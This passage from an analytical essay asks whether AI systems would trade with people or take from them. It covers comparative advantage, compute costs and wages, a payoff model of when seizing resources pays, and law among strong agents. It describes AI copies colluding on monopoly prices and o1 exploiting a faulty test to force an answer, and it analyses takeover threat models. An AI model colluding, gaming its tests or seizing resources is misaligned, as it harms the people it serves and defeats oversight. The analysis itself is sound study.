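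Rival firms can also lose their independence without merging, if they all rely on copies of one system. Economists' case for competitive markets assumes that no seller can set the price alone. Suppose 1,000 couriers, whose costs are $20 a parcel, all let copies of one system set their prices, and the number of parcels customers send is 100 minus the price in dollars. Ordinary competition would push the price down to about $20. But if each copy reasons that the others are running the same program and will reach the same answer, all of them may settle on $60, the price a monopolist would charge, even though the couriers have separate owners.

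Lawyers have faced a simpler version of this with companies. In *Copperweld* (1984), the United States Supreme Court held that a parent company and its wholly owned subsidiary could not conspire with each other under the main American antitrust statute, because they had a single interest. The court looked at interest and control rather than the number of legal entities. The same approach would treat a thousand copies under one owner as one trader. It would be harder to apply to the thousand couriers, who have separate interests but do not decide separately.

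### Prices inside one organisation

Even organisations with a common owner or purpose sometimes use prices. Coase mentions department stores that let their sections bid against one another for floor space. A clearer case is Feeding America, a charity that distributes donated food to food banks across the United States. The food banks have much the same goal of feeding poor people. The economist Canice Prendergast recounts in *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor* (2017) that until 2005 headquarters offered them truckloads in turn, without knowing what each one already had from local donors. The charity then gave the food banks an internal currency to bid for loads, and they began to get more of the food they were short of. This counts against the idea that AI systems with shared goals would have no use for a market.

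In 1988, Mark Miller and Eric Drexler's *Markets and Computation* proposed something similar inside computers, where small programs would buy processor time, storage and services from one another. They thought that as computer systems grew, a programmer who tried to allocate everything centrally would run into Hayek's problem. The underlying software would stop any program from reading or altering another's data or spending its funds, which is roughly what property law does for people. In a companion paper, programs pay rent for storage and lose it if they can't pay. Their bids for processor time rise the longer they wait, so even a low bidder eventually gets a turn.

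The traders in such a system do not need to be clever. Aldridge cites a 1993 experiment by Gode and Sunder in which programs bid at random, barred only from trades that would lose them money. Together, the programs were nearly as efficient as human traders, mostly because of the market's rules.

Engineers have built several markets for computing time. Spawn, an experimental system of the early 1990s, auctioned time on idle workstations. In 2009 Stokely and colleagues reported on a market at Google in which engineering teams bid for computing quotas, which led some teams to move their work to less crowded data centres. But most data centres still allocate work through a central scheduler, with quotas and priorities. Coase's rule explains this, because billing a program for each small calculation can take more computing than the calculation itself, while billing a department for a month of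 computing takes little by comparison. AI systems under one owner would probably do much the same, using instructions for small, frequent transactions and prices for large ones where the local copy has information the centre lacks.

### A market that stops serving people

If AI-run firms do trade with one another, their markets could still go wrong in a way that ordinary markets do not. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models an economy in which people own all the firms and decide how much electricity each machine gets, while software decides how much of the machine's output is goods for people and how much is more machines. Every new machine carries a copy of its maker's software. Each machine lasts for one round of production, so an ideal machine makes exactly one replacement and devotes the rest of its output to goods. People cannot rewrite the software,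 but they can choose what to pay for a machine.

In a made-up example, electricity is fixed and *H* million machines produce 4*H*/(*H* + 1) million units, each of which can be a machine or a consumer good. One million machines produce two million units. Half replace the machines and half go to people, which is the best possible outcome. Three million machines produce three million units, but all of them must go to replacing the machines, so people get nothing.

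Suppose a copying error creates a few machines that make 1.01 replacements each instead of one. If buyers can read the software perfectly, they can refuse to pay anything for these machines. Their owners then have no reason to give them much electricity, and the line dies out. Ely and Szentes prove that some sets of market prices protect the economy in this way, but others don't. If faulty and ideal machines sell at the same price, the faulty ones spread even though everybody can identify them. If buyers can't read the software at all, every machine has the same price and gets the same electricity, so the faulty line always outgrows the rest, and the only stable outcome is one in which machines make only more machines.

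In the case in between, buyers see a slightly inaccurate count of how many machines each machine made. Ely and Szentes conclude that however precise the monitoring, short of perfection, the only stable market outcome is again the one with no consumption. Suppose the count can be off by up to 0.05 either way, with large errors rarer than small ones. Buyers scrap the output of any machine whose count exceeds 1.05, since no ideal machine could produce that reading. A machine that makes 1.01 replacements fails this test about 2% of the time, so its line shrinks by about 1% a round. But a machine that makes 1.002 replacements fails only about eight times in 10,000, so its line grows by 0.12% a round and doubles in fewer than 600 rounds. If the count were more accurate, smaller faults would still spread in the same way.

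This depends heavily on the assumption that the chance of an error fades smoothly to zero at the limit. If every error up to 0.05 were equally likely, a machine making 1.002 replacements would fail the test 2% of the time and its line would shrink. The model's buyers also judge each machine by one reading. They never compare readings across a line, repair the software or notice that shops have fewer goods, although a faulty line that had grown to a tenth of all machines should be much easier to detect than a single machine. The model gives good reason to doubt that profit-seeking owners would stop slow drift on their own, but much less reason to expect consumption to reach zero. It also doesn't favour command, because a planner with the same readings and no power to rewrite the software would have the same problem.

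### Command, fast markets and ordinary markets

AI systems could coordinate in several ways. In the first, a singleton allocates resources by command. It moves ten megawatts from an aluminium smelter to a telescope because its plan gives the telescope higher priority, and nobody pays or receives anything. War economies have done a little of this. From 1943, the American War Production Board divided steel, copper and aluminium among the armed services and other claimants by quota, although factories still sold their output and paid wages. Nick Bostrom, who introduced the term "singleton", uses it more broadly, to include even a world government that left people free to trade.

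Superior planning alone would not produce a singleton. Coase's firm takes over a supplier because the supplier agrees to sell, but a rival with different aims has no reason to hand over its property just because someone else could plan its use better. A singleton would require a merger, common ownership from the start, or conquest. *Superintelligence 17*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, cautions that the book's brief treatment of worlds with several powerful agents probably doesn't reflect a wider consensus that a singleton is more likely. It names Robin Hanson as perhaps the loudest advocate of the opposite view.

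In the second arrangement, AI systems trade in markets too fast for people to enter directly. High-frequency share trading is an existing example, and in 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission noted that estimates typically put it at half or more of American share trading. When news changes the value of a share, the prices already on offer are out of date, and the fastest firms race to trade at them before the traders who posted them can withdraw them. In a 2022 study of the London Stock Exchange, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill found about one such race a minute for each large company's shares. Races made up about 20% of trading volume, and they most commonly lasted five to ten millionths of a second. A person takes about a fifth of a second to react, which is at least 20,000 times as long.

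People can still buy shares at the prices the machines set. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the races cost investors about 50 cents on a $10,000 trade. The larger worry is instability. In the 2010 flash crash, American share prices fell steeply and largely recovered within about half an hour. According to the research Aldridge reviews, high-frequency traders made the crash worse but did not start it.

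The speed of such a market is partly a choice. The American exchange IEX delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds, using a 38-mile coil of optical fibre. Other venues collect orders for a short interval and treat them as simultaneous, so that traders compete on price instead of speed. The drawback is that prices can't respond to news until the next auction. Taiwan's exchange replaced such auctions with continuous trading in 2020, and Aldridge reports that smaller companies' shares became easier to trade and more accurately priced. However, faster traders took more of the gains, and individual investors in those shares lost more. If somebody still had the authority to set the rules of an AI market that had become too fast for humans, they would face similar choices.

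In the third arrangement, ordinary markets continue and AI agents act in them for people. Ruth's system compares tyre prices, negotiates with a dealer's system and buys the tyres with her money. Aldridge notes that engineers have already agreed on standard ways for such agents to use tools, prove their identity and make payments. These standards don't determine who gets something scarce. If 50 agents want the last ten delivery slots on a Friday, the seller still needs a queue, an auction or some other rule. How well agents behave under such rules has to be tested by experiment.

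A single purchase can involve more than one of these arrangements. Ruth's agent buys diesel in an ordinary market. The supplier may protect itself against a rise in the oil price by trading futures with algorithms that act faster than any person. The supplier's scheduling system then directs the tanker that delivers the fuel, with no payment between the scheduler and the truck.

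## Whether AI systems would gain from trading with people

When Ruth's agent buys diesel this way, people do almost no work. They would keep a place in such an economy if they could do some of its work more cheaply than the machines. Those who expect that they could usually cite the theory of comparative advantage, which David Ricardo set out in 1817 to explain trade between countries. The theory is sound, but people often claim that it guarantees much more than it does.

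### What the theory guarantees

A producer has an absolute advantage in a good if it can make more of it per hour than another producer can. It has a comparative advantage if its opportunity cost is lower, meaning that it gives up less of other goods to make it. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* recounts Ricardo's example, in which England takes 100 hours to make a unit of cloth and 120 to make a unit of wine, while Portugal takes 90 and 80. Portugal is faster at both. If each country makes one unit of each good, England works 220 hours and Portugal works 170. But if England makes two units of cloth, Portugal makes two of wine, and they trade a unit of cloth for a unit of wine, each ends up with the same goods, and England saves 20 hours and Portugal saves 10.

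The same arithmetic works for an AI and a person. Suppose they can each produce software or care for the sick, at these rates:

| | Software per hour | Care per hour | Opportunity cost of one unit of care |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 100 | 50 | 2 units of software |
| Person | 1 | 5 | 0.2 units of software |

The person and the AI both gain if they trade a unit of care for anywhere between 0.2 and 2 units of software. If they trade one for one, the person spends an hour on care and gets five units of software, which would have taken the person five hours to write. The AI gives up five units of software for the care, instead of the ten it would have given up to provide that care itself.

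The theory of comparative advantage applies even to an AI that is better than people at everything, as long as its lead is larger in some jobs than in others. If the AI were exactly ten times as fast as people at every job, neither side would have a comparative advantage, but exact ties are unlikely.

### How much the person can earn

The AI needs only six minutes to provide the care that takes the person an hour, so an hour of the person's work replaces at most a tenth of an AI hour. If an AI hour costs $1, an employer would pay the person no more than 10 cents an hour, because an AI could do the same work for that amount. If finding, instructing and checking the person costs 20 cents per hour of work, the employer would lose 10 cents an hour even if the person worked for nothing, so the trade doesn't happen.

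In general, the highest possible wage is *ac* − *t*, where *c* is the price of an AI hour, *a* is the fraction of an AI hour that a person's hour replaces in the job that suits them best, and *t* is the transaction cost. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) derives a similar result for a whole economy, in which wages converge to the opportunity cost of the compute needed to do people's work.

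Comparative advantage determines which job the person should do but not what the job pays. Someone who can make half a unit of software or 2.5 units of care in an hour has the same comparative advantage as the person in the table, since they also give up 0.2 units of software for each unit of care. But an hour of their work replaces only a twentieth of an AI hour, so they can earn at most 5 cents for it.

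A wage of ten cents an hour is not as bad as it sounds if prices have fallen too. If an AI hour costs $1, ten cents buys five units of care or ten of software, while a person working alone for an hour could produce only five units of care or one of software. Someone who consumed only software and care would be at least as well off as before. But people on this wage could struggle to afford goods that AI does not make much cheaper, which may include land and the food grown on it.

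### The optimistic case

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024, reposted with clarifications in 2026), the economics writer Noah Smith accepts that AI may become better than people at every task, but argues that most people could still have well-paid jobs, many of them much like today's.

1. There will always be a limited amount of compute, and people do not need compute to work.
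2. Its owners will put it to its most valuable uses first.
3. Some useful jobs will therefore be worth less than the compute they would take, even if AI would do them better.
4. People will do those jobs, and a society that AI has made rich will pay well for them.

In Smith's example, an hour with an AI doctor is worth $1,000 to a patient, and an hour with a human doctor is worth $200. But the same compute could do $2,000 worth of electrical engineering. If engineers will pay $2,000 for it, a patient would have to pay at least that much for the AI doctor and would lose at least $1,000 on the appointment. If she sees a human doctor who charges $100, she ends up $100 better off.

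This works only if compute is expensive. The AI doctor's extra quality is worth $800 to the patient, so she prefers the human doctor only when the AI appointment costs more than $800 extra. If there is enough compute for all the engineering and the price of an AI appointment falls to $5, the AI doctor leaves her $995 better off, and the human doctor can't compete even by working for free.

A 2026 essay on the economics website Econlib compares AI to a master weaver in Lancashire in the 1800s. The master is twice as fast as his apprentice at everything, but he has the apprentice wind the bobbins because doing it himself would take time away from the loom. The essay also gives the example of radiologists, who still talk to patients and weigh up treatments even though algorithms are better at reading chest X-rays. This fairly describes today's AI, but an AGI could also talk to the patients.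 The essay acknowledges that wages would fall if compute became cheap enough.

Seb Krier of Google DeepMind argues that a person keeps a comparative advantage as long as the person and an AGI together produce even slightly more than the AGI alone. He expects this to last roughly 10 to 20 years. His argument is about complementarity, meaning that each makes the other more productive, rather than comparative advantage. A slight gain would not be enough to create a job, because the extra output has to cover the person's wage and the cost of involving them.

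The Centre for British Progress' *Even superhuman AI may not replace jobs* also treats the opportunity cost of compute as the main constraint. Workers keep their jobs and wages in its scenario where AI is an imperfect substitute for them, but wages and employment both fall to zero in its other substitution scenario.

Smith claims only that the good outcome is possible. In emails that the software engineer Steve Newman (2024) published in *Conversation with Noah Smith*, the two men agreed that people would have plenty of work if some natural limit prevented resources from being turned efficiently into ever more AI. A government could get the same result by capping the energy that data centres use. Without any such limit, many people could become very poor unless wealth reached them some other way. Smith added that this poverty would occur only if AI replaced human skills of every kind.

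The optimistic case therefore holds only if compute stays expensive for reasons that don't also make food and housing expensive. People must also be cheap to employ and able to move into whatever jobs AI leaves them.

### Starting another copy

Smith's first illustration is an investor who types faster than his secretary but still hires the secretary because his time is limited. If he could start a copy of himself for $1 an hour, the copy would do the typing. His opportunity cost would then be the $1 for the copy instead of the deal he misses while typing.

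Smith expects this objection and replies that no amount of abundance would make comparative advantage irrelevant. As AI produces more, society gets richer and spends more, which raises the value of AI's best uses and therefore the cost of using it for anything else. But the price of an AI hour depends on its least valuable use, not its best. Suppose there are a million AI hours a day, each with a use worth at least $1,000. An hour then costs about $1,000, and a person whose work saves a tenth of an AI hour can earn up to $100. If chipmakers can supply more hours at $1 each, they will keep building chips until the least valuable use is worth $1. The economy is then far richer, but the person can earn at most 10 cents for the same work.

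Smith also says that people in an economy producing $10 million per person would readily pay $2,000 for a doctor's appointment. They could afford it, but rich people today don't pay $2,000 for a glass of tap water, even though they can afford that too. They would pay it if they were dying of thirst and had no other water.

So it matters a great deal how quickly the supply of compute can grow. Smith cited Rock's Law, the observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years, as a sign that compute has bottlenecks of its own. But newer factories also make better chips, and if the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, a transistor costs half as much after four. Newman replied, and Smith agreed, that the world could keep building factories anyway, and could fall back on the previous generation if the next one became too expensive.

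Econlib's essay argues that compute may be near the physical limits on how cheap it can get. It reports that the cost of running a system as good as GPT-3.5, a 2022 language model, fell 280-fold in two years. By contrast, it says that shrinking the 48-nanometre spacing of today's transistor gates to the width of a carbon atom would raise density only 140-fold. But transistors cover an area, so this would fit about 20,000 times as many on a chip. Even if density stops rising, more chips can be built, and better software can cut costs without changing the chips.

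Compute could still stay expensive for a long time, because chip factories take years to build and demand could outrun supply. If a few companies controlled most of the world's chips, they might also hold back supply to keep prices up, which would raise the ceiling on human wages. The optimistic case is much more convincing for a decade or two of rapid building than for the long run.

### Inputs that could run more AI

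Even if AI hours stay expensive, that may be because something people also need is scarce. Suppose energy is the only scarce input and an AI hour takes one kilowatt-hour. A person whose hour of work replaces a tenth of an AI hour can earn at most the price of one kilowatt-hour in a ten-hour day. But a human body uses about 2.5 kilowatt-hours of food energy a day. If food energy costs at least as much as electricity, the person can't earn enough to eat. A higher energy price doesn't help, because it raises the price of food as fast as the wage.

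Suppose instead that chips are scarce, so that an hour of AI work takes 10 cents of electricity and $200 of chip time. The person can earn about $20 an hour, enough to buy 200 kilowatt-hours of electricity. This is why Smith insists that the constraint must be specific to AI. At present, the main constraint is mostly specific to AI. In 2025, renting an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, typically cost $2 to $3 an hour, including roughly 10 cents for electricity. But if chipmakers end the shortage, energy and land will make up more of the cost.

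An acre of American maize yields enough calories to feed about 20 people for a year. The same acre under solar panels could power about 30 H100s, including their cooling. A farmer might willingly switch from maize to solar panels if a data centre paid him more for the use of his land than he could earn from maize. He would gain from the trade, but his labourers and customers might not. Smith gives two precedents: agribusiness takes most of the water in the Colorado River, sometimes leaving nearby households short, and growing cash crops may have worsened a famine that killed millions in India in the late 1800s.

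Newman asked Smith to consider a planetary overlord who cared only about material wealth. Such a ruler would put every spare resource into chip factories, solar panels and mining robots instead of feeding inefficient workers. Smith compared this to the textbook case in which one person owns everything and everybody else starves. He expects governments to step in before that happens. They may well do so, but then government action would be protecting people's incomes, rather than comparative advantage.

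### Slow workers and wasted inputs

Newman points out in *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* that most jobs use valuable inputs, which a less capable worker may waste. Suppose one of Ruth's vans costs $20 an hour to run and an AI driver costs $1 an hour. The AI delivers ten parcels an hour, while a human driver delivers eight and causes an average of $1 in damage. Delivering eight parcels with the AI would cost $16 for the van and 80 cents for the AI, or $16.80. With the human driver they would cost $21 before any wage, so Ruth would lose $4.20 an hour by using the human even for free. If the AI cost $50 an hour instead, she could pay the human driver up to $35 an hour.

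People would therefore do best in work that needs few expensive inputs, such as keeping a neighbour company. Even there, an employer has to explain the job and check the result. Newman expects that an AI could finish many jobs in less time than it would take to tell a person what to do. In the care example, the person's hour saves the AI six minutes. If instructing and checking the person takes the AI 12 minutes, hiring them loses time. Scarcer compute would make the AI's time more valuable, but the trade would still lose money. At $200 for an AI hour, the six minutes saved are worth $20, but the 12 minutes spent cost $40.

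Delay can cost even more. If a factory's machines cost $10,000 an hour and stop for ten seconds while a person reads a message, the pause costs about $28. AI systems might also communicate in forms that no person can read, in which case every human worker would need a translator.

A good reply, at least for some kinds of work, is that a capable system could write clear instructions in any human language with almost no effort and wouldn't have to repeat them every hour. A 12-minute briefing spread over 1,000 hours of work takes less than a second per hour. If the AI then checks a twentieth of the work, and each check takes as long as doing that part itself, checking takes 18 seconds an hour, so the AI still gains most of the six minutes. People also don't need to understand what their employer is doing. As a reader of the economist David Friedman's blog remarks, receptionists don't have to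 understand surgery.

Transaction costs would therefore exclude people much sooner from jobs where they would hold up other work, such as reviewing each step of a fast production line, than from jobs where they wouldn't, such as spending a week repairing a remote fence.

### Moving to a new job

The wage ceiling of 10 cents assumes that the person does the job that suits them best. A programmer who cannot learn care work can earn at most 1 cent, because their work writing software replaces only a hundredth of an AI hour. So people who cannot retrain may earn much less than the 10-cent ceiling.

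Smith himself worries about this. He imagines that AI takes over medicine, but ten years later it is so valuable in other work that people are needed as doctors again, and by then the medical schools have closed. An American doctor trains for at least 11 years after secondary school, and few people would start if they expected AI to take over the job before they finished. Newman thinks jobs might change too fast for people to keep up at all.

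An AI could shorten the training by talking a novice through each step. This would help with jobs that need hands or a human presence, though the novice would then compete with robots, and anyone else could do the job just as easily. In some other jobs, customers are paying partly for the worker to be human. *What will remain for people to do* treats these preferences as a separate limit on automation, along with tasks that call for human moral judgment. Chess masters still make a living although computers play far better. But the customers who prefer human workers are mostly people, and they need an income to pay them.

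### Horses, toddlers and ants

Pessimists often compare human workers to horses, which had a comparative advantage in pulling things but still declined in number. The United States had about 20 million horses in 1912 and 4.5 million in 1959, according to a reader's comment on *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*. It has about 6.65 million now. Smith thinks the main problem was that city land and the time people spent looking after horses had become more valuable in other uses. Food mattered less, in Smith's view, because calories became cheaper.

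*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* replies that Ricardo's theory never applied to horses. In the theory, traders end up better off than if they were left alone, but horses did not own themselves and could not refuse to work. People can own land and learn new trades. If AI systems had no use for human workers, people could also go on working for one another, so long as they kept enough land and tools. The comparison with horses fails on all these points, but it does show that a worker with a useful skill can cost more to keep than the work is worth.

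Another reader of the same essay imagines that a toddler offers to cook your dinner from $77 worth of ingredients. You should refuse at any wage, because the toddler will probably ruin the food. The example shows how work can have negative value, but the parent could still ask the toddler to fetch a spoon. Adults, unlike toddlers, can also follow a recipe, keep a promise and do many jobs without supervision. The comparison would hold only if nearly all useful work were as far beyond adults as cooking is beyond toddlers.

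The best-known comparison is "We don't trade with ants", which implies that ants have nothing we want, or nothing we couldn't take. Grace (2023) disagrees, arguing that ants could clean pipes, chase pests off crops or look for leaks inside walls, and that nobody can force them to. She estimates that a million ants eat two kilograms of food a day, which would cost about $3 in sugar, and supposes that $5 would be enough to attract them. A colony of meat ants can strip a small carcass at about 70 grams a day, so it could probably clear the crumbs from the floor of a small cafeteria. A human cleaner costs about $35 an hour for the same work.

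Grace argues that we don't trade with ants because we cannot tell them what we want or what we would give in return. People and AI systems can talk to each other, so they don't face this obstacle and the comparison with ants fails. She adds that useful trades need few shared ideas. For example, both sides would benefit if we could offer ants honey in the garden in return for leaving the house.

People already cooperate with animals on this basis. In northern Mozambique, honey-hunters call to a wild bird, the greater honeyguide, which leads them to bees' nests and eats the wax they leave behind. Claire Spottiswoode and colleagues found in 2016 that hunters had a 54% chance of being shown a nest when they used their special call, compared with 17% when other sounds were used. People are far more intelligent than honeyguides, but the signal is simple and the hunters give up very little by leaving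 the wax.

But the bird knows where the nests are and the hunters don't. Ants can also do things we can't, such as walk through a crack in a wall, whereas an AGI could by definition do any work that people do. Grace accepts that people will eventually be less useful to AI systems than ants could be to us if we could talk to them. Even if people can communicate with AI systems, they need something to sell. That might be something other than labour, such as land or a legal permission, and an AI could gain from paying for it even if the owner's work was worth nothing.

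### Gains, transaction costs and a living wage

People who disagree about comparative advantage are often defending different claims. One is that gains from trade exist, which is almost certainly true, even for a superintelligence, because it only requires relative abilities to differ. Some people may still lose. In Ricardo's example, Portugal as a country gains by trading wine for English cloth, but a Portuguese weaver who cannot make wine may be worse off.

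A second claim is that the gains exceed the transaction costs. Whether they do depends on the job, the price of compute and what it costs an AI to instruct and check a worker, and no theorem settles the question. The third claim is that the trade pays a living wage. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* observes that people could keep a comparative advantage in a few remaining tasks but earn a fraction of today's wages. *Four scenarios of job reducing AI* adds that a worker needs a certain amount of food and space, and may not produce enough to pay for them.

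If the person replaces a tenth of an AI hour, hiring them costs 20 cents an hour and they need $15 an hour to live on, the price of AI determines which of the claims hold:

| Price of an AI hour | Value of the person's hour | Highest possible wage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $0.10 | none | No trade |
| $10 | $1 | $0.80 | Trade, but not a living wage |
| $200 | $20 | $19.80 | Trade, and possibly a living wage |

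For a person to earn the living wage, an AI hour must cost at least $152, or $1,520 if an hour of the person's work replaces only a hundredth of an AI hour. The $15 living wage could also change. If AI made food and housing so cheap that a person could live on 50 cents an hour, a wage of 80 cents would be enough. If data centres bid up the price of land, $19.80 an hour might not be enough.

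## Whether AI systems would trade or take

All of these wages depend on the assumption that an AI system either hires a person or leaves them alone. A strong enough system could also take what the person owns. Suppose an AI system with aims of its own runs a power company next to a farm. The farmer mends the company's fences, which saves the system $500 a year. Putting solar panels on the farmer's land would be worth $5,000 a year to the system. If it rents the land for $2,000 a year, it gains $3,000 a year. If it takes the land, it gains the full $5,000, minus the cost of using force. The theory of comparative advantage shows that the system gains more by hiring the farmer than by having no dealings with him, but the theory doesn't cover taking his land.

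Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, makes this point with the European settlement of the Americas. Ricardo's theory did not imply that Europeans would get richer by trading peacefully with Native Americans than by taking their land. The land could be worth more than the labour of the people living on it. The theory also assumes that every producer continues to exist, but a stronger party can remove a trading partner and replace it with a better one. If the power company can build a robot that mends fences more cheaply than the farmer, it loses nothing by replacing the farmer.

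### When seizure pays

A simple model shows what the choice depends on. An agent that tries to seize something succeeds with probability *p* and wins a prize *G*. If it fails, it loses *L*. If it doesn't try, it goes on trading, which is worth *T*. It does better by seizing when

*pG* − (1 − *p*)*L* > *T*.

Suppose the prize is 100, the loss 50 and continued trade 30. At *p* = 0.6, seizure is worth 60 − 20 = 40, so it pays. At *p* = 0.5 it is worth 50 − 25 = 25, so it doesn't. The two options are equal at (*T* + *L*)/(*G* + *L*), or about 53%. Changing one term at a time moves this threshold:

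| Case | Prize | Loss | Trade | Seizure pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 100 | 50 | 30 | 53% |
| Trade is worth nothing | 100 | 50 | 0 | 33% |
| Trade is worth twice as much | 100 | 50 | 60 | 73% |
| Fighting destroys 40 of the prize | 60 | 50 | 30 | 73% |
| Failure costs four times as much | 100 | 200 | 30 | 77% |

An AI agent's chance of taking resources by force depends on who controls weapons, networks and robots, and on whether people would notice the attempt in time to stop it. What it would gain depends on what it could do with the land, chips and power stations left after the fight. What it would lose if it failed depends on how people or other AI systems responded, for example by shutting it down or confiscating its assets.

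An agent can gain from buying people's resources as well as their work, and the cheaper those resources are, the less reason it has to seize them. If people will sell it the same land and chips, worth 100 to it, for 10, trade is worth 90 and seizure is the better choice only if its chance of success is above 93%. Patience also matters, because seizure would deliver its gains at once, while the gains from trade come year by year. Trade worth 1.5 a year forever is worth 30 today to an agent that discounts the future at 5% a year, but only 7.5 to one that discounts it at 20%, which lowers the threshold to 38%.

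As seizure becomes certain to succeed, the loss from failure stops mattering, and seizure is the better choice whenever the prize is worth more than the gains from trade. The blog post *Might law save us from uncaring AI* describes this case, in which the strong take property if its value, minus the cost of stealing it, exceeds the value of anything its owner might produce with it.

The model assumes an agent that has its own aims and no scruples about using force. Most people would not rob a frail neighbour even if they were sure of getting away with it, so the model, applied to people, would predict far more robbery than there is. Whether it would describe an AI system depends on what developers manage to build into that system.

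### The Earth's sunlight

Yudkowsky's essay is mainly a reply to people who expect superintelligences to leave the Earth alone because the solar system contains so much else. He imagines a system that surrounds the Sun with collectors. To spare the Earth, it would have to leave a gap and lose about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the sunlight it could collect. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but that doesn't give him a reason to pay. He also wouldn't buy a biscuit for $77, even if he would enjoy it that much, because he can buy biscuits for less elsewhere. In the same way, people could buy their sunlight only if they could do more with it, by the superintelligence's standards, than the superintelligence could.

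Yudkowsky's short answer to why an AI would want all the sunlight is that if a company built one that went off into the woods with one solar panel, the company would call it a failure and build a more ambitious one. He also cites a 2024 security test in which OpenAI's o1 model was supposed to break into a program that had failed to start because of a fault in the test. The model found another fault, used it to start a fresh copy of the program, and made the copy output the answer. Yudkowsky thinks that training systems on ever harder problems produces this kind of persistence. That seems right, but persistence at an assigned task is still far from wanting all of a star's output.

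In the model's terms, Yudkowsky's superintelligence is certain to succeed and gains nothing from trade, so even a tiny prize makes taking worthwhile. But a tiny prize is easy to outweigh. If the system would lose everything it had in a failed attempt, taking the Earth's sunlight would be worthwhile only if the chance of failure were below about one in two billion. A slight fondness for people would also be enough to save the Earth. Yudkowsky accepts this, but he doesn't believe anyone knows how to give a superintelligence that fondness. His argument is therefore a good answer to people who think the size of the solar system would protect the Earth, but a much weaker one to people who expect other powerful agents to object.

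The Earth would be worth far more to an AI system that hadn't yet left it, because the planet's land, power stations and chip factories would be nearly everything within its reach. But the system would also be weaker then and more dependent on people to keep those factories running, so seizing them would be hardest at that stage. The dangerous period would come if a system became able to take them by force before it had much to gain anywhere else.

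### Mosquitoes

One reply to the pessimists is that we don't trade with mosquitoes because, as with Grace's ants, we can't make them an offer. If mosquitoes could make and keep agreements, we could give them stored animal blood in return for never biting anyone, and both sides would gain. Wiping them out would be difficult and might damage their ecosystems, so the agreement could well be the better option, even for somebody who cared nothing for mosquitoes.

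The example refutes the idea that the strong always gain by destroying the weak, but it doesn't show that trade is generally cheaper, because eradication is a one-time expense and the blood costs money every year. If the blood cost $1 billion a year, the total at a 5% discount rate would be $20 billion in today's money, so a $15 billion eradication programme would be cheaper. Mosquitoes also take up hardly anything we want, whereas an AI system that kept people alive would have to pay for their upkeep and give up land and energy that could run more machines.

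The mosquitoes in this story can sell only an end to the harm they do. People might be able to sell the same thing to AI systems for as long as they could switch off a data centre or damage a power grid. But the AI systems would be paying people not to attack, and the payments would stop once people were no longer a threat.

### Law among the strong

Robin Hanson expects law to protect people better than shared values could. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), he compares preparing for a future with vastly more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. A retiree has few skills to offer, so he mostly needs the residents to respect his property. If robots use the same law to keep the peace among themselves and with people, Hanson thinks people's "retirement income" should buy them a comfortable place, if not a central one. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, he adds that modest savings now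 could support many surviving descendants if property rights remain secure.

*Might law save us from uncaring AI* tries to explain Hanson's claim by describing how this could work among agents with no sympathy for the weak. The members of a large group commit to siding with the victim in any smaller conflict. Anyone who wants to break the agreement has to recruit a majority in secret, and everyone they approach has good reason to report them. The members also have to worry about setting a precedent. Suppose five AI systems each own 19% of everything and people own the remaining 5%. If the systems rob the people and split the proceeds evenly, each goes from 19% to 20%. But if the robbery adds more than a 5% chance that the others will later gang up on a given system and take everything it has, that system is better off leaving people alone.

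The post acknowledges two weak points in this logic. A single agent stronger than all the others combined has nothing to fear from the law. And if a clear line divides the victims from everyone else, robbing them sets much less of a precedent. The five systems could all understand that the law didn't protect people, and feel no less safe from one another.

Colonial history suggests that the strong can draw such a line and keep to it for a long time. In *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823), the United States Supreme Court refused to recognise land titles that private buyers had obtained directly from Native Americans. Chief Justice Marshall explained that the European powers, to avoid war with one another, had agreed that only the discoverer of a territory could acquire its land. Native Americans kept a right to live on the land, but they could sell it only to the government that claimed it. At the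 Berlin Conference of 1884–85, European governments likewise agreed on rules for claiming the African coast, and no African ruler took part. In both cases, agreeing on rules among themselves made it easier for strong powers to take from weaker peoples, because they no longer had to fight each other over what they took.

Trade did not prevent this. Europeans and Native Americans traded furs and deerskins on a large scale, and colonists bought a good deal of land as well as seizing it. A legal victory was not always enough either. The Cherokee had farms and a written constitution, and in *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832) the Supreme Court held that Georgia's laws had no force on their land. The federal government had an army but was unwilling to enforce the ruling against Georgia. In 1838, its soldiers began driving most of the remaining Cherokee off that land, and thousands died.

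The retirement comparison has a similar gap. Old people are safe in most countries partly because their children vote and because nearly everyone expects to be old one day. AI systems would have no such reason to protect people, since they wouldn't expect to become human. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* recommends blurring the line between humans and robots by having many kinds of robots, mixtures of robot and human, and trade and friendship between them. It warns strongly against separate laws for the two groups. The advice is sensible, but "human or not" would still be an easy line to draw.

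Much would depend on who enforced property rights. Today the police officers who uphold a farmer's title to his land own homes themselves. If AI systems took over the police, the courts and the armed forces, the title would protect the farmer only as far as those systems were willing to uphold it. Hanson's proposal in *Chalmers Reply #2* has the same problem. He suggests that older generations pay younger ones to preserve particular loyalties, under enforced contracts, but these contracts would be a poor safeguard if the younger generations also ran the courts.

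### Letting AI systems own property

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose giving AI systems legal rights so that they have something to lose by breaking the law. The proposal concerns systems of very roughly human ability, which might escape human control but could not be sure of winning a fight. Under present law, the company that owns such a system may delete or retrain it whenever its aims differ from the company's. If a system expects this, its gains from trade and its loss from failure in the model above are both close to zero. Seizure is then the better choice for it at almost any chance of success, and threatening further punishment does not change that.

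Salib and Goldstein illustrate the conflict between people and AI systems with a table of made-up payoffs. If the two sides leave each other alone, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 5,000 and the victim gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 instead of 3,000. This is the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory.

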